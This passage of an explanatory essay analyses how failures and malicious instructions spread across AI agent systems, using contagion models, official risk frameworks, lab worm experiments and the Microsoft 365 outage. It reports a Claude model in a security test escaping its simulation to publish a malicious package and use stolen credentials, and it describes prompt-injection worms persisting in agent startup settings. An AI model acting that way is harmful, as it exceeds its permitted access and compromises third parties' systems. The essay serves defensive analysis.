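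The first reason is the strongest, and it underlies David C's December 2025 argument that prompt injection differs from SQL injection. Cline's issue-sorting agent illustrates the difference. The lack of an exact repair is a real departure from conventional security, but Mallah goes too far in claiming that such attacks have no analogue there.

Hayum and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, take a middle position. They regard secure inputs, monitoring and access control as long-standing concerns, but list four ways agents differ from traditional software. Developers can't fully specify an agent's behaviour, because it comes from billions of learned parameters. They can't trace a bad decision to a line of code. A compromised agent may show no sign except slightly wrong output. And after retraining a model, developers can't easily confirm that a weakness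 is gone everywhere.

In the shop, these differences would appear during the repair. An engineer can fix a payment form that rejects O'Brien's surname by finding the faulty rule, changing it and testing it with a list of names. If the coding agent obeyed a malicious ticket, the engineer can show that it no longer obeys that ticket, but an attacker could word another in countless ways.

The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Mallah accepts that least privilege, zero trust and layered defences still apply to agents, and wants NIST to extend its frameworks. He identifies three gaps in those frameworks: they assume predictable inputs and outputs, they don't settle whose instructions take priority among users, developers and agents, and they don't cover failures that arise from several agents interacting. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding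 Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that established principles still apply once adapted.

People still disagree about how far existing controls can be adapted. A check outside the model can stop the shop's coding agent from changing payment code at all. But if the retailer wants the agent to change that code in response to customers' complaints, the check would have to distinguish good reasons from bad ones, which existing controls weren't built to do. Mallah opposes relying on a second model for this because the same things may mislead both models.

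### Macros, service accounts and cross-site scripting

A sceptic could object that software blurred the line between data and programs decades ago. Word documents can contain small programs called macros, so a file that looks like data can also act as a program. In 1999 the Melissa virus used a macro to mail itself to the first 50 people in a victim's address book.

Service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people and often have broad permissions, raise a similar problem. If many users send requests through one such account, the database can identify only the account, not the user behind each request. This confused deputy problem existed long before people connected language models to databases.

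Cross-site scripting resembles prompt injection even more closely. A website displays text that a stranger typed, and the next visitor's browser runs part of it as a script, with that visitor's access to the site. In 2005, a script on the social network MySpace copied itself from profile to profile this way and reached more than a million profiles within a day. This was a cascading failure without AI, in which browsers ran data as commands.

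The objection therefore refutes the claim that agents were the first to mix data with commands or to spread an attack through trusted connections. It also supports using old remedies where they fit. For example, the shop should give each agent its own account for the same reasons that it should avoid shared service accounts.

The comparison with macros and scripts fails when it comes to repair, because a malicious instruction to an agent is harder to filter out. Word can tell whether a file contains a macro, and since 2022 Microsoft has blocked macros by default in files from the internet. A website can convert the characters that begin a script into harmless ones before displaying them. Both defences work because programs can recognise the form of a macro or script, and the script that spread through MySpace had to keep that form to work. A malicious instruction to an agent can be an ordinary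 English sentence, and a shop's support agent may reword it when writing a ticket, so a filter that looked for the original wording would miss it.

### How official schemes divide the problem

In its January 2026 request for information, NIST divided risks by origin. It asked about risks that come from the model: attacks through training data or through what the model reads, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody had tampered with. It excluded risks that agents share with other software, such as authentication flaws, and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

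That scope is a sensible way to keep the consultation manageable, but it would divide the three incidents awkwardly. Drift would fall outside it, as would most of Nx, whose one AI step might count as the excluded use of AI in an attack. Cline's second step would fall inside, but the cache and publishing token that turned it into a cascade are ordinary software risks. NIST did ask how securing agents differs from securing other software supply chains, and where existing practices may be unsuitable, so respondents could discuss the connections.

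NIST's planned AI guidance starts from conventional security controls. It will use overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular technology from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, many organisations already use the catalogue and have procedures for checking whether its controls work. The August 2025 concept paper calls AI systems "predominantly software" but says they bring different security challenges, according to ClearanceJobs.

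The concept paper proposed separate overlays for single agents and for multi-agent systems. On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed the project to follow an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still lists both agent overlays as proposed. The only draft available is an outline for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications.

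Once NIST's guidance for single-agent and multi-agent systems exists, the retailer will have trouble choosing which to apply. NIST describes a multi-agent system as agents that work in concert towards complex goals. The retailer bought one agent for support and another for coding, and may reasonably think of them as two single agents. But they exchange information through tickets and notes, so a failure can pass between them even if nobody meant them to cooperate.

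The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort risks by what is wrong with the system, using five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Cline's chain of failures fits at least two, because the issue-sorting agent had more permissions than it needed (privilege) and shared a cache with the release workflow (design and configuration). Accountability covers cases where nobody can work out which component caused an outcome, for instance because several agents each made part of a decision and kept separate logs.

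One hypothetical example of a structural risk involves both accidental faults and an attack. A small flaw makes a group of agents replan the same work repeatedly, until the traffic strains the system. Parts of it fail, and some agents produce false results that others accept. An agent then picks a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise another agent and expose private data. An operations team would see an outage, an AI team would see false output and a security team would see a breach, each correctly identifying part of the failure.

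OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, gives cascading failures their own entry, ASI08. The entry covers how a fault spreads and grows across agents, whether it began as a malicious input, a model's false statement, a corrupted tool or a poisoned memory. Other entries cover how the fault got in. This division suits a team that has to contain a failure before it understands the cause. However, ASI08 concerns agentic systems, so it doesn't fit the Drift theft, which spread from company to company through tokens alone.

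### Label steps, not incidents

A team can use any of these schemes if it applies them to one step at a time. For each step, it should write down what moved and from where to where, which credential carried it, and whether a model's output determined the result. If nobody knows, as with the entry to Salesloft's GitHub account, "unknown" is a better label than a guess. The attack on the shop from the start of this section then looks like this:

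| Step | Kind | Who responds | What they change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Support agent copies the email's instructions into a ticket | AI | AI team | What the agent may pass on from strangers |
| 2. Ticket database delivers the ticket to the coding agent | Conventional | Database team | Remove the ticket and any copies |
| 3. Coding agent weakens the payment code and copies a password into a note | AI | AI team | What the agent can read and alter |
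| 4. Pipeline deploys the code | Conventional | Payments team | Restore the old version and require approval |
| 5. Support agent mails the password to the attacker | AI | AI team | What the agent can read and send |
| 6. Attacker uses the password | Conventional | Security team | Revoke it and check what it opened |

The steps are numbered in the order they happened, but the security team should start with step 6, because revoking a password takes minutes and works regardless of what the model does. The payments team can restore the old code at the same time. The AI steps will take longer to fix, and the retailer shouldn't give the coding agent a new password until someone has dealt with steps 1 and 3.

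## Estimating how far bad instructions and errors spread

Revoking a stolen password takes minutes, but the text that led to the theft may meanwhile be spreading to other components. Whoever has to contain the failure needs to estimate whether it will stop spreading by itself, and how many components it will reach before it does.

The simplest route is a direct message, where one agent's output becomes part of another's prompt. The second agent may follow an instruction in it or accept a false claim, and then repeat it to others. The other route is through artefacts, which are anything agents store and later read, such as tickets, files and software packages. The writer and the reader don't have to run at the same time or know about each other. The cached files and the package in the Cline attack both carried the failure this way. Any agent or artefact that can pass on contaminated content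 is a carrier.

A mistake can spread the same way. Suppose the shop's support agent misreads a complaint and saves a note that the payment form rejects all Irish cards. The coding agent reads the note, rewrites the card check and saves its own note that the problem with Irish cards is fixed. The support agent now finds notes from two agents that agree there was a problem, but the coding agent's note only repeats the claim in the first.

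Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, distinguish infection, in which a receiving agent obeys harmful text and passes it on, from a second kind of spread, in which receiving agents respond sensibly to false information. The receiving agent does not have to malfunction in either case, and a search for compromised agents can find only infection.

### The reproduction number

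The reproduction number, R, is the average number of other components that one contaminated component contaminates. If R is 0.5, 100 contaminated components contaminate about 50 more, those contaminate about 25, and the total approaches 200. When R is below 1, each initially contaminated component leads to a total of 1/(1 − R) contaminated components, counting itself. That total is 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 20 when R is 0.95, so a small change in R has a large effect on the total when R is close to 1. When R is above 1, each generation is on average larger than the last.

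Wang and Saxena estimate R for agents as k × p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader both obeys it and passes it on. They model the spread as a branching process, in which each carrier independently produces a random number of new carriers. Even when R is above 1, a chain can die out early if its first few carriers happen to contaminate no other agents.

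To find the chance of that, let q be the probability that a chain started by one carrier eventually dies out. The chain through any one reader ends if the reader isn't contaminated, which has probability 1 − p, or if it is contaminated but its own chain dies out, which has probability pq. All k readers have to end in one of these ways, so:

q = (1 − p + pq)^k

The smallest solution between 0 and 1 is the answer, and 1 − q is the chance of an outbreak that never dies out. For p, Wang and Saxena used success rates from a published test of prompt injection:

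| Model | Attack success | Readers needed for R above 1 | Outbreak chance, 10 readers | Outbreak chance, 20 readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 10 | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 4 | 95% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 4 | 97% | over 99% |

These success rates probably overstate p, because an agent can obey an instruction without passing it on. But in another test, attacks that adapt to the target succeeded much more often, at 63.3% against GPT-5.4. At that rate, two readers per message are enough for an instruction to keep spreading. All these models are older than today's leading systems, so the method is more useful than the exact results. Spread depends on p multiplied by the number of agents that read each message, so a company that halves p by buying a more resistant model gains nothing if it also doubles the number of readers.

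The shop's notes store has only two readers. With p at 10.7%, R is about 0.2, so an instruction that copies itself from note to note would soon die out. If the shop later let 40 agents read the store, R would rise to about 4.3. Even when R is low, an instruction can reach the payment code in one successful hop, from the support agent to the coding agent. A low R therefore doesn't prove that the shop is safe, and the shop still needs the map to see how few steps separate an outsider from something valuable.

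### Agents and artefacts together

A single R hides what happens when contamination moves back and forth between different kinds of component. Suppose that a larger company has measured these averages:

| One contaminated... | Agents it contaminates | Artefacts it contaminates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Artefact | 0.5 | 0.6 |

One artefact can contaminate another, for example when a program copies a template into new files. If the AI team looks only at agents, it sees an R of 0.6 and expects each outbreak to end after about 2.5 carriers. The team that maintains the files sees the same R and expects the same outcome.

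Both are wrong, because each carrier of either kind produces an average of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 new ones. This is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in the table, the factor by which the number of carriers eventually grows in each generation. Here it equals the row sum because both rows have the same sum. Starting from one carrier, the 25th generation alone contains about eleven on average.

If the company halves the cross-links from 0.5 to 0.25 without changing how readily agents contaminate agents or files contaminate files, the largest eigenvalue falls to 0.85. The contamination then dies out after reaching about 1/(1 − 0.85) = 6.7 carriers in total for each initial one.

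Satoshi Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a test for this situation. If each class alone has an R below 1, contamination across the two together still grows when the product of the cross-links exceeds the product of the amounts by which each R falls short of 1. In the company's case, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The company could get below the threshold by lowering one of the cross-links to 0.3, since 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. But that is still too close to the threshold, because if it lowered the link from agents to artefacts, a single contaminated agent would still lead to about 70 carriers before the spread ended.

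Matsuoka's example has two classes of agent. Networked agents can write messages and shared data, and more isolated agents use some of what the networked ones produce.

| One contaminated... | Networked agents, before | Isolated agents, before | Networked agents, after | Isolated agents, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

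The largest eigenvalue falls from 1.092 to 0.381 when the organisation isolates messages, quarantines imported content, prevents agents from changing their stored settings and removes carriers faster. With these controls in place, one contaminated networked agent would lead to about 1.7 carriers in total. Matsuoka invented all eight entries to illustrate the method, so the drop to 0.381 is not evidence that such controls work that well. The figures count only lasting compromises, such as a malicious rule in an agent's memory, and not an instruction that disappears when the conversation ends.

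For simplicity, models like this treat all carriers in a class as alike, although agents may run on different AI models and some have far more readers than others. They also assume that the supply of uncontaminated components never runs out and that every parameter stays fixed, although real defenders would disconnect components once they noticed trouble. An update that reaches every agent at once doesn't fit the model, because no carrier passes it on.

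### Contagion experiments

In 2024, researchers first showed that instructions could spread between agents, using small or simulated systems. In Prompt Infection, agents in one team passed a malicious instruction to each other. Agent Smith put a doctored image into the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million. The agents chatted in pairs, and almost all were soon compromised. Morris II used email assistants that the researchers had built themselves. In one set-up, about one in five emails written by a contaminated assistant compromised another assistant.

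*AgentWorm* (2026) studied this spread in OpenClaw, the agent platform that the Cline attacker installed on programmers' machines. The researchers ran the unmodified software on an isolated network. A single message led an agent to save an instruction in its startup settings, carry it out after restarting and pass it to agents it encountered later. According to Matsuoka, the full attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, and the instruction survived five restarts in all 90 persistence tests.

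The success rate depended heavily on the model, at 40% for the most resistant of the five and 84% for one of the most compliant. Assuming that every agent has five active contacts in each cycle, *AgentWorm* converts these rates into reproduction numbers of 2.0 and 4.2. The paper also models clean-up, after which an agent can be contaminated again. If operators clean 5% of contaminated agents per cycle, about 95% of the population ends up contaminated, even with the most resistant model. By the same formula, cleaning half of them per cycle would still leave about 37% contaminated. These are projections from trials on a few machines, and real networks are much less uniform.

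*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) directly measured spread through shared artefacts and found it very uneven. In runs of about 50 steps, 43% of the agents contaminated by step 30 did not contaminate any others, while the top 20% caused 62% of further infections. The three worst spreaders directly contaminated 19, 16 and 12 others. R fell below 1 as fewer uncontaminated agents remained, so the total number of contaminated agents grew roughly linearly instead of exponentially. A model that keeps R fixed would have predicted far too many cases towards the end of the runs.

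Uneven spread also changes the chance of an outbreak starting. Suppose each carrier has eleven readers and a 10% chance of contaminating each one, so R is 1.1. The branching formula gives a 19% chance of an outbreak. If instead nine in ten carriers contaminate none of their readers and the tenth contaminates all eleven, R is still 1.1, but the chance of an outbreak falls to about 2%. Most contaminated messages in such a system spread no further, which can make it look safe until one reaches a widely read agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* recommends screening what the most widely read agents produce, since that could prevent a large share of the spread for relatively little work.

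### How teams of agents amplify mistakes

The experiments above used instructions designed to spread. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (*From Spark to Fire*, 2026) studied false statements, including ones that could arise by accident. They built teams of three or four agents in six popular frameworks and gave the first agent an outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted how many agents repeated the notice or relied on it.

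In five of the six frameworks, every agent did so in every run. In the sixth, the average was 89%. Some teams included an agent to review the others' work, but that didn't reliably stop the error.

The researchers had put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust. In a separate test, they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it corrupted the team's final output. The bare claim had a success rate close to zero in nearly all settings. When they reworded it as a routine instruction, it succeeded in at least 85% of runs in five frameworks and in 32% to 52% in the sixth. Teams of agents therefore amplify errors that look like something they should accept, as a note from a colleague's agent often does, but not every small error.

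How far an error spread also depended on how the team was organized. In two frameworks, a central agent hands out work to the others and collects the results. An error that started with the central agent reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7% of the agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. In the shop, both agents read the notes store, so it probably deserves the closest attention.

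Xie and colleagues derive a condition for an error to grow at first: βρ(A) > δ. Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from another in one round, and δ is the chance that it drops the error. A is the matrix of which agents read which, and ρ(A) is its largest eigenvalue. ρ(A) is 4 for five agents that all read each other and 2 for a central agent that exchanges messages with four workers.

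For a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it, ρ(A) is zero. The condition for errors not to grow is therefore met, but an error can still spread all the way to the end of the chain before it stops. In a test with chains of five agents, 92% of the agents ended up with the planted text. The shop's route from an email to the payments service is mostly a one-way chain, so an eigenvalue would make it look safer than it is. The retailer should multiply the chances that a bad instruction gets through each step. If the support agent passes on a malicious request half the time and the coding agent acts on it half the time, one such email in four gets through.

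That chain test used a random, meaningless codeword, so it was easy to see where it had spread. The shop could estimate its own figures by sending a codeword through a test copy of its system and counting the tickets, notes and replies that contain it after each step. These counts measure copying but not obedience. They are still useful because an instruction can't travel far if no component copies it.

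Xie and colleagues argue that teams of agents become harder to correct the longer a mistake persists, an effect they call consensus inertia. When they intervened at step 2, an average of 1.0 rounds of work had relied on the error, compared with 3.9 at step 6. But this measure counts the bad work done before the correction, which would grow with delay even if the agents accepted every correction at once. The result is good evidence that late corrections leave more to clean up, but weak evidence that agents resist correction.

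### Why teams check less

Errors last longer when nobody looks for them. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. It repeated the comparison with five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs for each arrangement.

In one task, a team of agents and a single agent each built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose how many cases to miss. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with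 Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it missed sick patients, or tried to fix the problem. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Each programmer tended to stick to its own part, even after seeing a problem that a single agent would have dealt with. Across the models, the single agent led by an average of 24 points, and a statistical analysis attributed 84% of that lead to these three behaviours. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its judgements, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

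On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview this time had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on other work.

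Letting the agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and planted no errors, so their experiment measures checking, not how errors spread. Still, less checking means a lower δ in the growth condition. The shop has this weakness because the support agent is responsible for replies, the coding agent for code, and neither for whether O'Brien can pay.

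### The false tweet of 2013 and today's trading agents

In April 2013, someone hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report about Barack Obama. US shares lost $136 billion in value within minutes because automated trading systems acted on the report before anyone checked it. The trading systems were working as designed, using a source that was usually right, and the attacker didn't compromise any of them.

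Wang and Saxena tested three language models by giving each a holding of 300 shares and an invented headline about an investigation into the company's accounts. GPT-5.6 Luna sold shares in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 100%. When the models sold, they almost always sold the whole holding.

The researchers also replayed the 2013 tweet. When it named Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When they replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96%. It had apparently recognized the incident rather than evaluated the claim, and recognition wouldn't help against a new hoax. Luna nearly always held its shares, usually because the report was unconfirmed.

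They then put copies of these agents into a simulated market for one stock, where other traders bought whenever the price fell below the stock's true value. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. The researchers counted a price fall of at least 5% as a crash. When the agents behaved like DeepSeek, the invented headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% with 200 and every run with 300 or more. The agents sold everything within one cycle, faster than the other traders could buy.

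In the runs described so far, nothing spreads from one agent to another, because every agent reads the same headline. Selling can spread between agents when they also react to each other's sales. In another set of runs, with no attacker, a large investor's sale lowered the price by 2.6%. DeepSeek's agents sold as their losses grew, and 300 of them turned the dip into a crash in 94% of runs. Luna's agents ignored price changes and did not add to the fall.

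When agents acted on their own schedules, between one and ten minutes apart, 400 of them crashed the market in 13% of headline runs instead of all of them, although 600 still did so in 97%. These results are for a thinly traded stock, and a crash takes more agents in a deeper market. The simulated agents were also much simpler than a real trading system. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that many agents that use the same model and read the same news can turn one false item into a large loss, but it is a poor basis for forecasting a real crash.

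Automatic controls outside the model worked well, but only if they stopped trading. A rule that froze new orders after a sharp fall cut the average drop after the fake headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. A rule that sold an agent's shares once the agent had lost 3% made the drop worse, because each round of forced sales triggered the next. The stock lost over half its value in 400 of 450 simulated shocks under this rule.

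### What has happened outside the laboratory

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They base their main conclusions on the 115 that had passed peer review or had at least ten citations, and treat the other 82 as signs of where the field is going. These criteria select for established work, but the experiments in it may still be small.

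The survey finds ample work showing that harmful influence can move through messages, shared storage, group decisions and delegated permissions. There is less evidence on whether the connections between agents cause the harm. To show that, researchers have to remove the connection and see whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. Yang and colleagues, who examined 44 evaluations and benchmarks, list such comparisons among the open problems, along with comparable measures, tests that work across different designs, and evaluations of open systems in which agents come and go. Srinivasan and colleagues removed the connections by running the same tasks with a single agent. Yang and colleagues also point out that connecting agents can reduce risk.

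In deployed systems, contamination has spread mainly through ordinary artefacts, such as the public packages used in the Nx and Cline attacks. Matsuoka describes a security test, disclosed by Anthropic in July 2026, in which a Claude model that was supposed to be in a simulation published a malicious package in a real public package library. Over about an hour, 15 systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get into further systems. The package itself didn't make the 15 systems publish more packages, so they didn't pass the infection on.

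Researchers examined 98,380 add-ons for agents in two public collections and confirmed 157 as malicious, but their study did not show an outbreak that spread by itself.

The evidence for instructions that keep spreading from agent to agent comes from laboratories. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a more elaborate scenario, in which a hidden instruction lies dormant in many agents until a later message triggers widespread destruction. He found each part of this scenario somewhere, but no case that combined them all. Some cases may have gone unnoticed, since two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted about its tests hadn't detected the intrusions. Nobody has yet checked these models against a reproduction number from a real outbreak among deployed agents, because no such number exists. A company can use the models to compare designs and decide which connections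 to cut first, but not to forecast how many components it will lose.

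## Failures that spread without an attacker

A failure can also spread without contamination, as when lines in a power grid trip one after another. Overload spread similarly through Microsoft 365 on 12 and 13 November 2026, when millions of people lost their work email for most of a day.

Microsoft published its final explanation, the *Post Incident Report* (2026), on 20 November. Ten days later, Doug Madory used traffic data from many broadband providers to reconstruct the outage in Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026).

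### The Microsoft 365 outage

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, pass through a group of servers called the network gateway. In July, Microsoft changed the code on these servers and introduced a defect involving a lock, which lets only one processor core at a time use shared data while the others wait. The more cores a server has, the more of them can be waiting. Microsoft missed the problem because it had run its load tests on less powerful servers with fewer cores. The gateways then ran for more than three months without trouble.

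Three ordinary conditions then coincided:

- Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was out of service. Microsoft's final report puts this down to planned maintenance. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which explained the preliminary report, had put it down to an unrelated fault.
- About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved automatically onto the gateways that Exchange used.
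- North American traffic reached its daily peak.

According to Microsoft, the gateways could normally have handled all three at once. With the defect, they began to freeze. Failover, the automatic transfer of work from failed servers to healthy ones, then sent their traffic to the remaining gateways, which froze as well. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateways had stopped responding.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
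| --- | --- |
| 12 November, 16:20 | Microsoft's official start of the incident |
| 17:33 to 17:34 | Exchange traffic falls in Santiago and Chicago |
| 17:49 | Half of the 32 locations that went dark are below half their normal traffic |
| About 18:35 | Total Exchange traffic is down 84% |
| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers start restoring the earlier code |
| About 11:20 | Traffic begins to recover |
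| 16:10 | Microsoft's official end of the impact |

The official times come from 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the time the repair began comes from Office Watch, and the other times come from Madory. He puts the start of the outage at 17:35, over an hour later than Microsoft does, probably because he measured the collapse in traffic rather than the first problems.

Microsoft partitions its network by region, but Charles Lamanna, the executive who explained the outage publicly, acknowledged that the partitions "did not stop the cascading failure". Teams and several other services avoided the worst of the outage by switching to other routes, but Exchange was too large to switch.

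According to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*, Microsoft had no evidence of a cyberattack, and none of the causes it lists involves AI. But its list of affected services includes Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant that EchoLeak had targeted.

### Why the healthy servers failed

Suppose 100 gateways share traffic equally and each runs at 80% of its capacity. If 14 go out of service, the other 86 must carry all the traffic, so each runs at 80/86, or about 93%, of its capacity.

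That is still below the limit, but delays grow much faster than load. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random and a server handles them one at a time. The average time a request takes is then the handling time divided by the unused fraction of capacity. A request takes 5 times as long as the handling alone at 80% load, and about 14 times as long at 93%.

Suppose a hidden defect freezes any gateway whose load passes 95%. If one more of the 86 gateways fails, the load on the rest rises to 94%, which is still safe. If a second fails, the load rises to 95.2% and all the others freeze. An operator who relied on the load tests would expect the group to survive six more failures, because only then would the remaining gateways reach 100%.

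Each failure in such a group makes the next one more likely. Contagion between agents tends to slow down as uncontaminated agents run out, but an overload speeds up. A reproduction number measured from the first few failures of an overload would therefore be far too low.

Clients such as Outlook and phones make the overload worse by trying again when they get no answer. Infoblox found that connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above the expected level, while responses fell to about 73% below it. If demand on the 86 gateways in the example grew by 68%, each would receive 156% of the load it could handle.

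The last figure illustrates the mechanism and isn't an estimate of Microsoft's actual load. The 80% starting point is invented, and the 68% counts attempts to connect, which may need less work than a full request for someone's mail. The attempts also peaked after most gateways had failed.

### Why restarting didn't help

Restarting the frozen gateways did not bring the service back because, Lamanna wrote, waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed each one as it returned. In the example, normal demand requires the capacity of 80 gateways, and retries raise that to 134. If engineers restart ten gateways, each receives more than 13 times the traffic it can handle.

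A metastable failure is an outage that sustains itself after its trigger is gone. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a simple one, in which a server can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A client resends its request after waiting four steps for an answer.

On those figures, the danger begins when a brief surge leaves more than about 140 requests in the queue. With 100 in the queue, a new request waits about three steps, so its client doesn't retry, and the server clears the queue at a rate of five requests per step. Above about 140, a new request waits over four steps, so its client sends it at least twice. The server then receives 60 requests per step and can answer only 35. The queue grows, the waits lengthen and clients send third copies, even though people are making no more requests than usual. The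 server also spends much of its time on copies of requests it has already answered.

According to Farahbakhsh and colleagues, limiting the number of retries doesn't remove this risk. In their model, exponential backoff does remove it, by increasing the wait after each failed attempt, usually doubling it. They prefer having the server answer original requests before retries, because this avoids the extra delay. Servers can also reject some requests to help stop a cascade.

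Madory calls the Exchange outage a metastable failure. Restarted gateways were swamped, which fits that description, but the defect was still on the servers until engineers began restoring the old code at 07:20. A restarted gateway could therefore freeze at a load it would have handled without the defect. Connection attempts eased overnight, but responses stayed low until the repair took effect. This suggests that the defect helped keep the service down, though traffic data can't show how much it contributed.

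Microsoft engineers restored the earlier code and brought large groups of gateways back together, sometimes more than half of a region, so that more servers shared the waiting traffic. The company's automatic recovery tools had no procedure for an outage this broad. By 18:10 on 13 November, traffic was about 6% above its expected level, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*.

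Metastable failures are rare but occur surprisingly often in widely reported cloud outages, according to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025). *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 22 such failures at 11 organisations. Retries helped sustain more than half of them. That study also classed at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade as metastable. Both samples include only outages that somebody had written up, so they don't show how common metastable failures are among all failures.

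GitHub had a similar outage in October 2026. According to the website Network Incidents, a partial network fault cut some connections between GitHub's job-assignment service and its databases. Calls to the databases waited for an answer instead of failing at once, and they piled up until the service ran out of memory. GitHub's engineers moved the jobs to a healthy region, which then began to fail too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs failed to start within five minutes. GitHub's service runs build pipelines like the shop's, so an outage there could leave a coding agent waiting for results that don't arrive.

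### How retries multiply

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose a shopping app calls an order service, which calls a payments service, which calls a database, and each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. If the database is down, the payments service calls it four times before reporting an error. The order service then calls the payments service again, up to four times in all, and the app does the same with the order service. One tap in the app can therefore produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 calls to the database. If an AI agent operates the app and also makes up to four attempts, the maximum rises to 256.

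The maximum occurs only if every call fails. If each call fails independently with probability f, and N is the maximum number of calls, the average number is (1 − f^N)/(1 − f):

| Database calls that fail | Average calls, three layers | Average calls, three layers and an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 47 | 92 |
| 100% | 64 | 256 |

Engineers like retries because they add almost no load during a minor fault, but retries multiply most when the database is least able to handle the load. The agent's extra attempts make no visible difference until almost every call fails, so a test with a few random errors wouldn't reveal the problem.

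The usual remedy is to let only one layer retry. If the agent alone made four attempts, the database would receive four calls instead of 256. Setting this up requires someone to know about every layer, and the retry settings often come with another company's software. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites research in which default retry settings raised computing resource use to more than ten times the normal level.

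### Agents as clients that retry

An agent's retries are harder to limit than an ordinary client's. A programmer can set an ordinary client to try a request at most four times, but an agent tries as many times as the model requests, unless the program running it enforces a limit. After an error message, the model may also reword the request or try another tool that depends on the same database. A limit on identical calls would miss these attempts.

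Retries can also repeat actions. Suppose the shop gives its support agent a refund tool. The payments service makes a refund, but its confirmation gets lost, so the agent requests the refund again and the customer receives the money twice. The service can prevent this by requiring a unique number for each refund and ignoring repeats. This works only if the agent's program reuses the number when it retries instead of creating a new one.

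A coding agent could keep an outage going in the shop's build pipeline by repeating its requests. Suppose the pipeline can run 12 builds an hour and the agent normally requests 8. One morning a faulty test slows every build. The agent waits ten minutes for each result, then requests the build again, making up to four requests per build. The pipeline now receives up to 32 requests an hour. Even if it still completed 12 an hour, up to 40 would be waiting after two hours.

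An engineer then repairs the test, but the pipeline stays overloaded. Clearing the 40 builds would take over three hours, so every new build still waits longer than ten minutes and the agent keeps sending copies. Two small changes would prevent this. The agent could check whether its first build was still in the queue before requesting another, and the pipeline could cancel an old build when a newer copy arrived.

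### Services that depend on AI

Kelly (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 outage* that users had trouble reaching both Copilot and their mail in November. When the networks or login systems beneath an AI service fail, any work that depends on the service also stops.

If both of the shop's agents use the same model provider, an outage there stops them both, even though they look like separate components. The map of the system should therefore have an arrow from the provider to each agent. When the provider recovers, the support agent may answer a day's email in an hour and send the coding agent a day's tickets at once. A backup provider helps only if it has spare capacity. If thousands of companies switch to the same backup within minutes, they can overload it, as Exchange's traffic overloaded the remaining gateways.

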